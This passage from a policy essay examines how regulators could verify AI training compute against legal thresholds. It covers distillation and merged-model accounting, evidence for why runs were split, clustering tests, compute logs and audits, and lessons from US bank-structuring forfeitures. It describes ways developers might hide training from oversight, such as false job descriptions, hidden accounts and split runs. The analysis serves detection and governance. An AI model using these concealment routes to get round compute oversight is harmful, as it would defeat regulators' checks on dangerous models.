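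A chip's raw count would also differ from the legal total, because it would include the operations used to recompute activations, which the European guidelines leave out. A developer who recomputes all activations uses about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. A model with a legal total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would appear in the ledger as 1.07 × 10^25, a false alarm caused entirely by recomputing activations to save memory. Either the processor would need to identify these operations, or the rule would have to be rewritten to match what chips can count.

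### Distillation leaves no trace in the weights

The ledger would not include the teacher's compute, however large the teacher was. A student model that starts from random weights would begin at zero, and one that starts from old weights, as in *s1*, would begin with the compute used to train those weights.

The chips that run the teacher could sign its outputs, but the signature would be lost once someone copied the text into a new file. Tracing a model's lineage would then depend on the developer's own records of where the training data came from. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declared. This might reveal an undeclared teacher, but it would also flag developers who had better data or algorithms, and those who had distilled openly.

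### Shared ancestors

Merged models create the opposite problem, because careless accounting would count some of the compute several times. K2-Horizon's five reinforcement learning runs all started from the same model, which had taken about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the record for each result would include that amount. Adding the five totals when the team merged the models would give at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. But the chips had performed the shared work only once, and the true total was still about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

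To avoid this, the ledger has to store a list of jobs as well as a running total. A merged model's compute is then:

total = sum of the compute of every *different* job in its lineage

Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the shared base once and adding the separate training of each model. The European guidelines require providers to include the training of merged weights but don't mention shared ancestors. Counting the base once is the natural reading, since the Act concerns the computation used for training, and the base was trained only once.

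Counting every job once can still overstate what a model can do. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains ten models separately, using 10^25 FLOP for each, and then combines their weights into one larger model. The sum is 10^26 FLOP, but the combined model may not be much more capable than the best of the ten. They recommend counting only the largest single total, 10^25, though they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's guidelines point to the full sum, which leaves less room for hiding compute but may discourage a useful technique.

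### Missing records

A hardware ledger could only cover training on chips that support it. Developers would keep using open models trained on older chips, and those weights would have no record. Honest work could also break the chain of records later. An engineer might average a few checkpoints on an ordinary processor, and no secure chip would have signed the fingerprint of the resulting weights.

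The system would need a default compute count for such weights, preferably an estimate from the 6 × N × D formula, with N taken from the weights and D from the original developer's published figures. A default of zero would let anyone clear a model's history by processing it outside the secure chips, while a default above the threshold would penalize everyone who built on an old open model. For a checkpoint average, the engineer could supply the original files and repeat the averaging on a secure chip, which would restore the chain of records.

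If a developer can do neither, the model's total remains unknown. Someone may have removed the missing record on purpose, but it could equally be missing because someone accidentally deleted a file, a supplier went bankrupt or the model predates the ledger.

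## Evidence of why a workload was split

Adding up the compute used across a model's lineage shows whether the model crossed a threshold, as long as the records are complete. If part of the total is missing or undeclared, an investigator has to find out why the developer split the work. The evidence has to come from documents, costs, statistics and people, and almost all of it could have an innocent explanation.

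### Documents and fault logs from the time

Before a large training run, engineers usually write a plan that compares the options for chips, sites and schedules. Suppose engineers wrote in the plan for a two-site run that the local grid could supply only half the power needed, and circulated the plan months before training began. That plan is good evidence that they split the run for an ordinary reason. Fault logs can provide similar evidence for a run that stopped and restarted.

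An explanation for splitting a workload is stronger evidence if it was written before a regulator asked for it, because anyone can write a convincing one afterwards. Even an earlier plan could be a cover story, so records kept by outsiders are more reliable. For example, a power company has its own copy of a letter refusing extra capacity, and a cloud provider has its own repair tickets.

Missing documents are harder to interpret. It would be odd for a company to spend $100 million on a run without writing down why it used two sites. But a university group that restarts its jobs by hand may never write anything down, and even Meta's fault logs have gaps.

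A plan that mentions the rule is not necessarily incriminating, since lawyers at a large company should have raised the threshold with the engineers. "Keep the run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP so that we don't have to notify the Commission" is lawful planning if the total is 9 × 10^24. It becomes evidence of evasion if the people who wrote it knew the true total was higher.

### Whether the practice is older than the rule

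Developers can't have designed a practice to avoid a rule that nobody had thought of yet. BigScience was training BLOOM in 20-hour jobs in 2022, before European legislators had settled on a compute threshold. Developers may expect a rule well before it takes effect, so the relevant date is when they could first have expected it. In California, SB 1047 included a threshold of 10^26 operations more than a year before SB 53 became law.

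A practice that began after the rule is only weak evidence of evasion, because training methods change often. DiLoCo dates from late 2023, so nearly everyone who uses methods like it adopted them after governments had begun to regulate by compute.

Comparing a company's projects can help show why it split a workload. If its jobs became shorter on every model, including small ones far below any threshold, the most likely cause is a new scheduler or a less reliable cluster. If they became shorter only on models approaching the threshold, the rule is a more plausible cause, although breakdowns, which are most common on the largest models, could also explain the change.

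A long history of splitting workloads makes evasion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the purpose of the practice can change. For example, a company that has linked two sites since 2021 could start reporting only one of them in 2026.

### The cost test

Ordinary engineering lowers cost or risk even where no rule exists. An investigator can therefore ask whether the developer would have chosen the same arrangement if there had been no rule. If it cost more than the obvious alternative and brought no other benefit, the developer must have had another reason, and avoiding the rule is one candidate. As a sum:

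unexplained cost = extra cost of the arrangement − value of its benefits without the rule

Suppose a training run would cost $100 million at one site, and splitting it across two sites would take 10% more compute, adding $10 million. The original site has no spare power, and a larger grid connection would take six months. If the company expects the finished model to earn $5 million a month in profit, using a second site avoids a delay that would cost $30 million. If the original site had plenty of idle chips and power, the company would need another reason to spend the extra $10 million.

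The test works poorly when developers split a workload over time, because stopping and restarting costs so little. At $2 per chip-hour, a week on 10,000 chips costs about $3.4 million. If the developer ends the job every week and takes ten minutes to restart it, the lost time costs about $3,300, or 0.1% of that. A developer might accept such a small expense for any reason. Disguising training as other work is much more revealing, because it slows training considerably and an honest developer would gain nothing from it.

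Privacy and resilience also cost money. Hospitals that use federated learning accept extra computation and administration because they can't pool their patients' records. A company may pay for spare machines or a distant site as insurance against failures, and that spending will look wasteful in a year without a serious failure. Investigators should judge the value of these benefits by what the developer knew at the time.

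Outsiders can easily overlook other costs. A company with a three-year contract for chips at a second site pays for them whether or not it uses them, so using them adds little expense. Managers also sometimes make bad decisions.

Passing the test doesn't clear a developer either. A developer could link two sites because of a real power shortage and then leave one of them out of its report.

### Totals below a threshold

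Investigators may be suspicious of a very capable model whose training compute is below a threshold. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI abilities, and some had used considerably less compute than that, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site.

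backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the totals include post-training, so Anthropic did not reach the low figures by leaving out reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" allows for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more.

Being under California's threshold was therefore normal for one of the leading developers in 2026. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. IT之家 reported that Anthropic had been recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company that had kept its models small to escape regulation would have been very unlikely to recommend that change. If honest developers routinely train strong models below a threshold, finding another strong model below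 it is almost no evidence of evasion.

Total training compute can also fall from one model to the next for commercial reasons. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training at the time, and couldn't readily scale it up enough to match GPT-4.5's total.

Outsiders also misjudge these totals. A passage quoted by Simon Willison says that after Ethan Mollick published an article about new AI models in 2025, Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Nesov had guessed that some Claude Opus models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, and lowered the guess after McCandlish's statement. An investigator could therefore find a large gap between either company's declared total and an outside estimate even though the company had declared everything.

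### Tests for clustering

One model just under a threshold may be a coincidence, but an unusually large number of models there suggests that developers are reacting to the rule. Economists developed tests for this kind of clustering, mainly to study taxes and benefits.

In a bunching test, the researcher sorts cases into narrow bands by size and counts the cases in each band. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many cases those bands would contain if nobody had reacted. The result is the excess:

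excess = (actual count − predicted count) / predicted count

Emmanuel Saez used this approach in 2010 to study an American tax credit. The incomes that self-employed people reported clustered at the point where the credit reached its maximum, but the incomes of people who earned only wages did not. Employers report wages to the tax authority separately, so wage earners have much less freedom to choose what income they report.

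A density test looks for a sudden jump at the threshold itself. In Justin McCrary's version from 2008, the researcher estimates how densely the cases lie immediately above and immediately below the line, and calculates:

θ = ln(density just above) − ln(density just below)

If nobody has adjusted their position, θ should be close to zero. A cluster of cases below the line and a gap above it make θ strongly negative.

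Both tests need a lot of data, and there may be only a few dozen models near the European or Californian threshold. For example, 40 models might be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP of training compute, with a threshold at 10^26. The band from about 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 covers one-twentieth of that range, so it should contain two models on average. It would contain five or more by chance about 5% of the time, so an investigator who accepts that risk of a false alarm would need to find at least five models there.

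Suppose two of the 40 developers understated their totals to get into the band. The number of models in the band would reach the test's threshold of five only about 30% of the time, so the test would usually miss them. With 4,000 models and the same share of cheating, the band would contain about 390 models instead of the 200 expected otherwise. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than 30, so the test would almost certainly detect the cheating.

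The band is also narrower than the uncertainty in many estimates. Its upper end is about 1.26 times its lower end. Erben and colleagues found that two standard ways of estimating compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If typical errors were that large, only about a quarter of the models that belong in the band would have estimates that fall within it.

Public lists of models also have gaps. Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. It warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of models could easily be four times higher than its projections. Models that somebody wanted to hide are especially likely to be missing.

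Even a convincing cluster of models just below the threshold would not identify the evaders. If five models fall in a band where two would be expected, the test can't show which three are extra, and the developers of all three may have planned openly to stay below the threshold. Developers also like round numbers, so a team might choose a budget just under 10^25 FLOP even if no rule used that number.

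A cloud provider has far more jobs than models to analyse, so clustering is easier to detect among one customer's jobs than among models. But jobs also cluster at the operator's time limit. If the customer has used different numbers of chips, the investigator can check whether the limit explains the clustering. Under a 24-hour limit, jobs on 2,000 chips perform about twice as many operations as jobs on 1,000. If the larger jobs instead end after 12 hours, so that all the jobs perform about the same number of operations, the time limit can't be the reason. The investigator would still have to rule out an ordinary habit of ending each job after a fixed number of training tokens, which produces the same pattern.

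### False declarations and hidden accounts

A false declaration, such as describing a training job as a weather simulation, has no engineering benefit, so it is usually stronger evidence of concealment than any pattern in the jobs themselves. The same is true when a developer disguises the link between two accounts, for example by opening one under an invented company name.

Inaccurate booking forms and multiple accounts can also be innocent. The person who books the chips may not know what the engineers will run on them, or may copy last year's form. A reseller may have filled in the form. Large companies often have several accounts because departments have separate budgets, or because the company bought another business that already had its own account.

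Customers may also want to keep secrets from the cloud provider. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and develop their own AI models, so a customer that competes with them has good commercial reasons to describe an unreleased model vaguely. It has much less commercial reason to make a false statement to a regulator that has promised confidentiality.

An investigator can link the accounts through payment details, staff logins, traffic between them, or weights that one account saved and the other loaded. A link suggests concealment only if the developer denied it or tried to hide it. Even then, the investigator has to find out what the developer was concealing, as with the false accounts in the distillation dispute.

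### Messages and whistleblowers

Messages between staff can show the reason directly. If a manager writes "leave the Ohio site out of the number we send to the state", there are few innocent explanations. One is that a different form might cover Ohio, which is easy to check.

Most messages don't show clearly why a workload was split. Engineers joke, complain about regulations and speculate about other people's decisions. A remark that splitting a run "also keeps us under the limit" may describe a welcome side effect of a choice the team had already made because of a power shortage. Investigators need the whole conversation, including the messages where the team weighed other options.

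A whistleblower can point an investigator to accounts, sites and documents that no detector would find. But one employee may know only part of the plan. A technician who sees half of a run at one site and is told not to discuss the other half might reasonably suspect evasion, even though the company has already declared the run's total compute. Some whistleblowers also have a grievance against their employer, which is a reason to check their account against the records but does not make it false.

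### Weighing the evidence in one case

Courts have their own tests of intent, but an investigator deciding what to look into next can combine the evidence with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how often an item of evidence would turn up in the two situations:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the developer is hiding the total / chance of it if the reason is ordinary

A ratio above 1 makes hiding more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. The investigator starts with the odds before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by each ratio in turn:

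new odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

Suppose a company in California trains one model at two sites, using 6 × 10^25 operations at each. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the state's threshold, but the company hasn't released the model, so its transparency report is not due yet. Suppose also that one in 20 companies with this pattern is trying to hide the total. The starting odds that this company is doing so are then 1 to 19.

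The percentages below are invented too. The last column gives the probability of hiding if the investigator ignores that item and keeps the others.

| Evidence | Chance if hiding the total | Chance if the reason is ordinary | Likelihood ratio | Result without this item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site is below the threshold | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 50% |
| The accounts are in two company names | 60% | 20% | 3 | 28% |
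| A power company refused extra capacity at one site before the run | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 83% |
| The company linked the same sites before the rule | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 70% |
| The second account's form describes the training as answering customers' questions | 50% | 1% | 50 | 2% |

The five ratios multiply to 22.5, so the new odds of hiding are 22.5 to 19. This raises the probability of hiding from 5% to 54%, which is still close to even.

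The false form has the largest effect on the probability, which drops from 54% to 2% without it. The pattern that set off the alarm, with each site below the threshold, barely changes the probability, because most honest two-site runs of this size would also produce it.

The form's ratio of 50 depends heavily on how often honest customers fill in such forms wrongly, which nobody seems to have measured. If that error rate were 5% instead of 1%, the ratio would be 10 and the probability of hiding would be 19%. If the investigator discovered that the provider's software had filled in the answer automatically, the form would not be evidence either way, and the probability would return to 2%. Asking who completed the form would therefore be a better use of time than measuring either site's compute more precisely.

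Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the items are independent under any given explanation. They may not be here, because if the company had recently bought a small business, that could explain both the other name on the account and an outdated form. Counting both items at full strength would then exaggerate the evidence. If the investigator treated the two as a single item with a ratio of 50, the probability would be 28%.

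### A log of every workload

Much of this evidence is easier to find if companies record it as they work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in November that AI companies log all their computing, publish a summary and have an independent auditor verify it. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, so their proposal tracks how a company divides its computing rather than whether one model has crossed a threshold.

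Each entry in the log would cover one workload and give the type of chip, the time window and the chip-hours used. For research and training jobs, the company would also record:

- the person responsible for the job;
- the code and datasets;
- any other workloads that the job started;
- the AI agent that launched it, if there was one.

For answers to customers, the log would show the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed back into training. It would also include conversation transcripts, unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping them.

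The company would then convert all the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and have AI and human reviewers sort the work into categories. In Dean and Larsen's example, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. The rest goes to misuse monitoring and other research. Idle compute includes spare machines and downtime, so a company could account openly for capacity lost to breakdowns.

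They suggest publishing the results every two weeks, for example, with an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research.

When a run is split into many jobs, the most useful parts of the log would be the links between jobs and the names of the code and datasets. An auditor could use them to follow a restarted run from one job to the next, or to find reinforcement learning attempts that a cloud provider had mistaken for ordinary customer use. If an AI agent had split the work, the auditor could trace the split to the job the agent was running in, and perhaps to the agent's instructions.

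But the log would need changes to enforce a compute threshold. It does not record why a job ended, and research jobs do not have to record which weights they started from. It also records usage in chip-hours, which an auditor would have to convert into operations. Adding the scheduler's exit code and a fingerprint of the starting weights to each entry would take little work, and would let an auditor answer many of the questions that make honest restarts look suspicious.

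### Whether to trust the log

The obvious weakness of the log is that the company being checked writes it. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives might lie, that staff might stretch the categories without outright deception, and that some employees might run a secret project without their leaders' knowledge. They consider the basic version "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with additional measures, an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They published the proposal quickly, and in the blog version they describe themselves as "not very confident in any given detail".

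An error of 6% may be tolerable for a rule about shares of compute, but where a rule sets a threshold for one model, an auditor who approved a log with that error could miss an entire regulated model. A company running 100,000 chips at the speed of Meta's Llama 3 run would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the 6% refers to the company's total compute, the uncertain part is about 7.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than seven times the European threshold and about three-quarters of California's.

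In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's work into confirming that the compute they can see went to the uses the company claims and confirming that the company has no compute elsewhere. A log can help with the first task, but it won't show a data centre that the company never entered, so the auditor also needs purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills.

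An auditor can check the entries against independent measurements, for example by recording the current flowing into a sample of chips and comparing it with the declared work, as in Kimpson's experiment. This method depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly runs training while the auditor is making those recordings, the method may later fail to detect hidden training.

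Penalties for false statements would also make a log more believable. Dean and Larsen want companies to include the summaries in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry greater liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully to avoid signing something untrue.

Anthropic has voluntarily published a snapshot of how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An evaluator inside the company can ask an engineer why a job ended and learn reasons that the logs don't record.

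A log is most convincing when false entries would have to agree with many records the company doesn't control. A company could easily invent one hardware fault, but inventing 400, with matching repair tickets at the cloud provider and replacement chips from the supplier, would take the cooperation of many people at several companies.

### Proof without code or weights

Developers can share much of this evidence without exposing trade secrets. A letter from the power company, a scheduler's time limit and a list of failed machines contain no code or weights. For a design document, developers can black out unrelated passages and show the rest to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

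Cryptographic fingerprints can protect more sensitive records. On the day engineers finish a plan, the company deposits the file's fingerprint with an outside party. If a dispute arises two years later, the company shows the plan to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint. A match proves that nobody has changed the file since the deposit, though the plan might have contained a false reason from the start.

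The same method works for a whole log. The company deposits a fingerprint of every entry as it writes it, and the auditor later picks entries at random and asks for the evidence behind them. If a share f of the entries is false and checking an entry always exposes a false one, the chance that n checks find nothing is:

(1 − f)^n

If 2% of entries are false, 150 random checks would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The company would have to reveal details of 150 jobs, possibly out of hundreds of thousands. Sampling all entries with equal probability works less well when the false entries are few and very large, so an auditor should sample entries in proportion to the compute they cover.

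For some entries, the auditor may need to confirm that the declared code produced the declared result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a sealed environment for this check. Equipment on the network records what goes into and comes out of the developer's machines, and the sealed environment repeats some of the computation and compares the results. It releases only a statement in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "these two jobs belong to one run" or "the total is below 10^26".

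Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the repeated computation. They let a developer convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without showing the data behind it, but producing one still takes vastly more computation than the calculation itself.

David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking a treaty could not be deployed today. Lui (2026) argues in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking that training stayed below a compute threshold is probably more demanding than checking that a data centre did no training at all.

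Systems that check workloads by recording data and repeating calculations will also produce false alarms, because results can differ slightly between chips and recording equipment can lose data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for testing to identify the typical false alarms and their causes before anyone relies on such a system. It cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs.

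## How the law on split bank deposits treated innocent people

Since 1986, American law has forbidden people to split bank deposits to avoid a report, and writers on compute rules took the word "structuring" from it. The offence depends on a person's purpose, as does the proposed definition of compute structuring. But investigators often inferred the purpose from a pattern of small deposits, and seized the money before asking the owner to explain the deposits.

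### The rule on cash deposits

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. They must also add up a customer's transactions within one day, so a shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday does not.

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". It covers the second shopkeeper if they split the money to avoid the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The money does not have to come from crime, but prosecutors must prove that the customer split the transactions, knew that banks report large ones, and intended to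 avoid a report. Cronan (2018), in *Testimony of John P. Cronan*, told Congress on behalf of the Justice Department that the law "does not punish people for merely depositing $9,000 in a bank".

The banking rule relies on a purpose test partly because banks add up cash only within a single day. The European compute rule has less need for one because it adds up a provider's training compute over a model's whole life.

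### Whether people had to know it was illegal

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash to pay towards his debt. An official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. The banks had to report large cash payments too, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each at several of them and used these to pay $76,000 of the debt.

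Ratzlaf admitted trying to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him. The penalty clause at the time applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, but the trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Ratzlaf even if he didn't know structuring was illegal. Until 1993, federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court rejected it, ruling five to four that the government had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

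Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring "is not inevitably nefarious". People might make small deposits because they feared a bank's reports would attract burglars, or because they wanted to hide their wealth from a former spouse. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The opinion also quoted an 1873 ruling on a two-cent tax on cheques of $20 or more, under which a person could lawfully avoid the tax by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

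Justice Blackmun argued in dissent that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions. He also argued that requiring proof that the person knew about the ban on structuring would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority replied that juries could infer knowledge of the ban from a defendant's conduct.

Congress removed the requirement eight months later, in September 1994, by giving the structuring offence its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors still had to prove that defendants intended to avoid the report, but no longer that they knew structuring was a crime.

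Some people kept their deposits under $10,000 on the advice of their own bank. Randy Sowers, a Maryland dairy farmer, described his family's case at a 2015 hearing that the House Ways and Means Committee published as *Protecting Small Businesses from IRS Abuse* (2017). When his wife brought in $12,000 from a festival, the teller suggested staying under $10,000 next time to avoid filling out a form, and she did. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later seized about $66,000 from the couple, who settled for $29,000. Peter Roskam, who chaired the hearing, said that a restaurant owner who followed such advice would be guilty under the law.

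### Seizures based on deposit patterns

Most of the controversy concerned civil forfeiture, in which the government sues to keep property without having to convict its owner. These lawsuits are formally against the property, so they have names like *United States v. $35,651.11 in U.S. Currency*. To seize a bank account, agents needed a warrant from a judge, who had to find probable cause that someone had committed the offence. The owner had no chance to speak before the judge issued the warrant. To keep the money, the government had to show at a later trial that someone had more likely than not committed the offence.

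The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, studied these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). It randomly sampled 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and dropped five that didn't fit its criteria. It could determine where the money came from in 278 of the rest. In 252 of those, or 91%, it found no evidence of an illegal source or of any illegal activity apart from the alleged structuring. Most of these cases involved businesses that handled a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

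The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

The auditors also read records of 229 interviews with owners. An owner can appear in more than one row below.

| What the owner told investigators | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Knew that transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form | 166 |
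| Admitted deliberately staying under $10,000 | 166 |
| Both of the above | 141 |
| Wanted to keep the transactions from the government | 39 |
| Gave a reasonable business explanation, such as an insurance limit or cash needed to buy stock | 54 |
| Gave another reason, such as bank fees, personal safety, avoiding paperwork or someone's advice | 30 |

People can illegally structure money they earned honestly, so the 91% figure is not a false-alarm rate. The 141 owners who knew about the form and deliberately stayed under $10,000 make up 62% of those interviewed, and many of them may have broken the law. But some could have stayed under the limit for a reason other than avoiding the form, such as insurance, so the study doesn't show how many owners were innocent of structuring. It found, however, that a programme meant to disrupt criminal enterprises mostly took money from people with no other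 known crime.

Investigators relied mainly on the deposits themselves. TIGTA examined warrant applications or similar documents for 235 cases. In 89% of the cases, investigators listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and in 86% they listed transactions on consecutive days. But in 29% they also listed transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid reports would have had little reason to make.

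Some applications contained better evidence of purpose. In 40% of cases investigators had interviewed bank staff, such as a teller who remembered a customer taking back some cash to get below the reporting limit. But the documents included evidence from a pre-seizure interview with the owner in only 3% of cases. Agents usually interviewed owners after the seizure, often before telling them that their money had been taken. Only five of the 229 owners were told beforehand that they had a right to remain silent, which is a reason for some caution about the admissions. Owners gave reasonable business explanations in 54 cases, but TIGTA found evidence that agents had considered them in only 11.

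Of the 301 investigations in the sample, only one owner's case reached a judge for a final decision, and she won because the government had filed too late. In at least 37 cases, a promise not to prosecute appeared to be part of the settlement. Because almost everyone settled or gave up, the courts had little chance to learn how often the initial suspicion was wrong.

The agencies also had a financial interest in making seizures. State, local and other federal agencies that helped with an investigation could request up to 80% of the proceeds. By September 2015 they had received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from seizures over four fiscal years. Ford (2015) argues in *Due Process for Cash Civil Forfeitures in Structuring Cases* that this arrangement encouraged too many seizures.

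The IRS objected to the study's distinction between legal and illegal money, because the structuring law makes no such distinction.

### A gun shop's insurance limit

Andrew Clyde, who owned a gun shop in Georgia, testified at the 2015 hearing. Since 2004 the shop's insurance had covered at most $10,000 in cash lost outside the building, so the company never took more than that to the bank at once. When President Obama proposed new gun laws in late 2012, sales surged, and the shop took in more than $1 million in cash over five months.

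On 12 April 2013, two IRS agents told Clyde that they had already taken $940,313 from the company's account, most of its money. The deposits they treated as structured included one of just $1,628. Clyde had to borrow $80,000 to keep the business running.

In May, the government offered to keep $325,000 and return the rest. It said in the same email that it would not challenge Clyde's claim that he had earned the cash legitimately. After a hearing in July, the judge got the government to return $440,000 to the shop. Three days before the trial, Clyde gave up $50,000 to recover the rest. Including that $50,000, the case cost the company $149,336, or about 16% of the money seized.

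No court decided why Clyde had kept the deposits small, and this is only Clyde's side of the story. But the insurance policy was nine years old, and the agents could have asked to see it before emptying the account. Ford describes a similar case, in which the IRS seized about $35,000 from Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer whose insurance had the same limit. Nine months earlier, the IRS had examined the grocery for structuring and found no violations. The government dropped the case about ten months after the seizure.

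### The reforms of 2014 and 2019

On 17 October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money solely for structuring, except in "exceptional circumstances" and with a senior official's approval. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. They had already been falling, but much more slowly. At the hearing in February 2015, the IRS commissioner, John Koskinen, apologised to anyone the agency had treated unfairly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS apologizes for seizing bank accounts of small businesses* (2015).

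Koskinen told the House Ways and Means Committee that the exception could cover regular deposits just under the limit over a long period. Robert Johnson, a lawyer whose organisation represented several of the owners, replied that nearly all the cases before the committee fitted that description. In March 2015 the Justice Department adopted its own restrictions, which generally required prosecutors either to bring criminal charges before seizing the money or to show probable cause of a link to other illegal activity.

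The government also invited people to ask for their money back. According to *Written Testimony of John D, Fort* (2018), the IRS granted 174 of the 208 petitions it could decide itself and returned $9.9 million. The Justice Department had the final decision on another 256 petitions because those cases had gone through the courts. The IRS recommended relief in 194 of them, but the department granted only 41.

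According to Cronan, the reasons for refusal included criminal convictions, evidence of money laundering or tax crimes, and further structuring after the seizure. The department's rules also required reviewers to presume that a forfeiture was valid without reassessing the original evidence, so an owner who had settled because fighting the case cost too much could not use this process to show that the evidence was weak.

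Congress made the main restriction permanent in July 2019. Under section 5317 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the IRS may use civil forfeiture to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. The IRS has 30 days to notify the owners it can find. If an owner asks for a hearing within 30 days of being notified, a court normally has another 30 days to find probable cause of both the structuring and the link to other crime. If the court doesn't find it in time, the IRS must return the money.

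The 2019 limits apply only to the IRS, and structuring legally earned money is still a crime.

### What applies to compute

An insurance limit is an ordinary reason for a series of similar deposits below a legal threshold, just as a scheduler's time limit is for a series of similar training jobs. In Clyde's and Dehko's cases, the insurance limit equaled the reporting threshold. Insurers, legislators and engineers setting compute budgets all like round numbers, so even a series of jobs that all stop just below a legal limit is weak evidence that anyone meant to evade it. An investigator who notices such a series should ask for the scheduler's settings, just as the IRS could have asked for an insurance policy.

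The banking cases also show that a purpose test protects people only if someone applies it early enough. The structuring law required intent throughout this period, but most owners suffered the serious harm before anyone heard their explanation. Jeff Hirsch and two brothers, who ran a distribution business in New York, waited two years and nine months for the government to agree to return $446,000, even though a forensic accountant had found nothing wrong with their books. A company with a suspended training run could not wait that long, because its model would be out of date. Even a five-month wait like Clyde's would cost about $72 million if it left 10,000 chips idle at $2 per chip-hour.

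A developer under that kind of pressure might accept a fine just to restart the machines. The regulator could then count the payment as a successful case and never learn that the detection was a mistake.

An investigator needs more than the pattern to prove purpose. In the banking cases, the better evidence included customers taking back cash at the counter when they heard about the form. The closest equivalents for compute are false descriptions of computing jobs and incriminating staff messages.

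### Where the comparison breaks down

According to Johnson, the IRS seized money in about 2,500 structuring cases between 2005 and 2012. It could not have interviewed every American business that takes cash, but far fewer companies train frontier models, so a regulator could speak to every developer concerned before acting.

Those developers also have lawyers and would find it hard to claim that they had never heard of a compute threshold, so the question that divided the Supreme Court in *Ratzlaf* would seldom arise. They also have more evidence to offer than a grocer, who might have only an insurance policy and a cash book, because a large training run produces plans, fault logs and power contracts.

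The reasons for acting without warning also differ. The IRS said it often seized accounts before interviewing their owners because the owners might otherwise move the money. A developer can't move a data centre overnight but could delete logs or copy a model's weights within hours. That risk could justify securing the records quickly, but it is a weaker reason to stop the chips from running.

Missing a violation could also be much more serious with AI. If a bank customer avoids a report, the government loses information that might have helped it catch a criminal. If a developer hides the training of a dangerous model, many people could be harmed. Suppose a missed violation would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary inspection. An inspection would then be worthwhile even if the chance of a violation were only about 1%. Stopping a run does far more harm than inspecting it, so the chance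 of a violation would have to be much higher to justify stopping one. But the danger of missing a violation doesn't make a series of short jobs stronger evidence that the developer meant to evade the rules.

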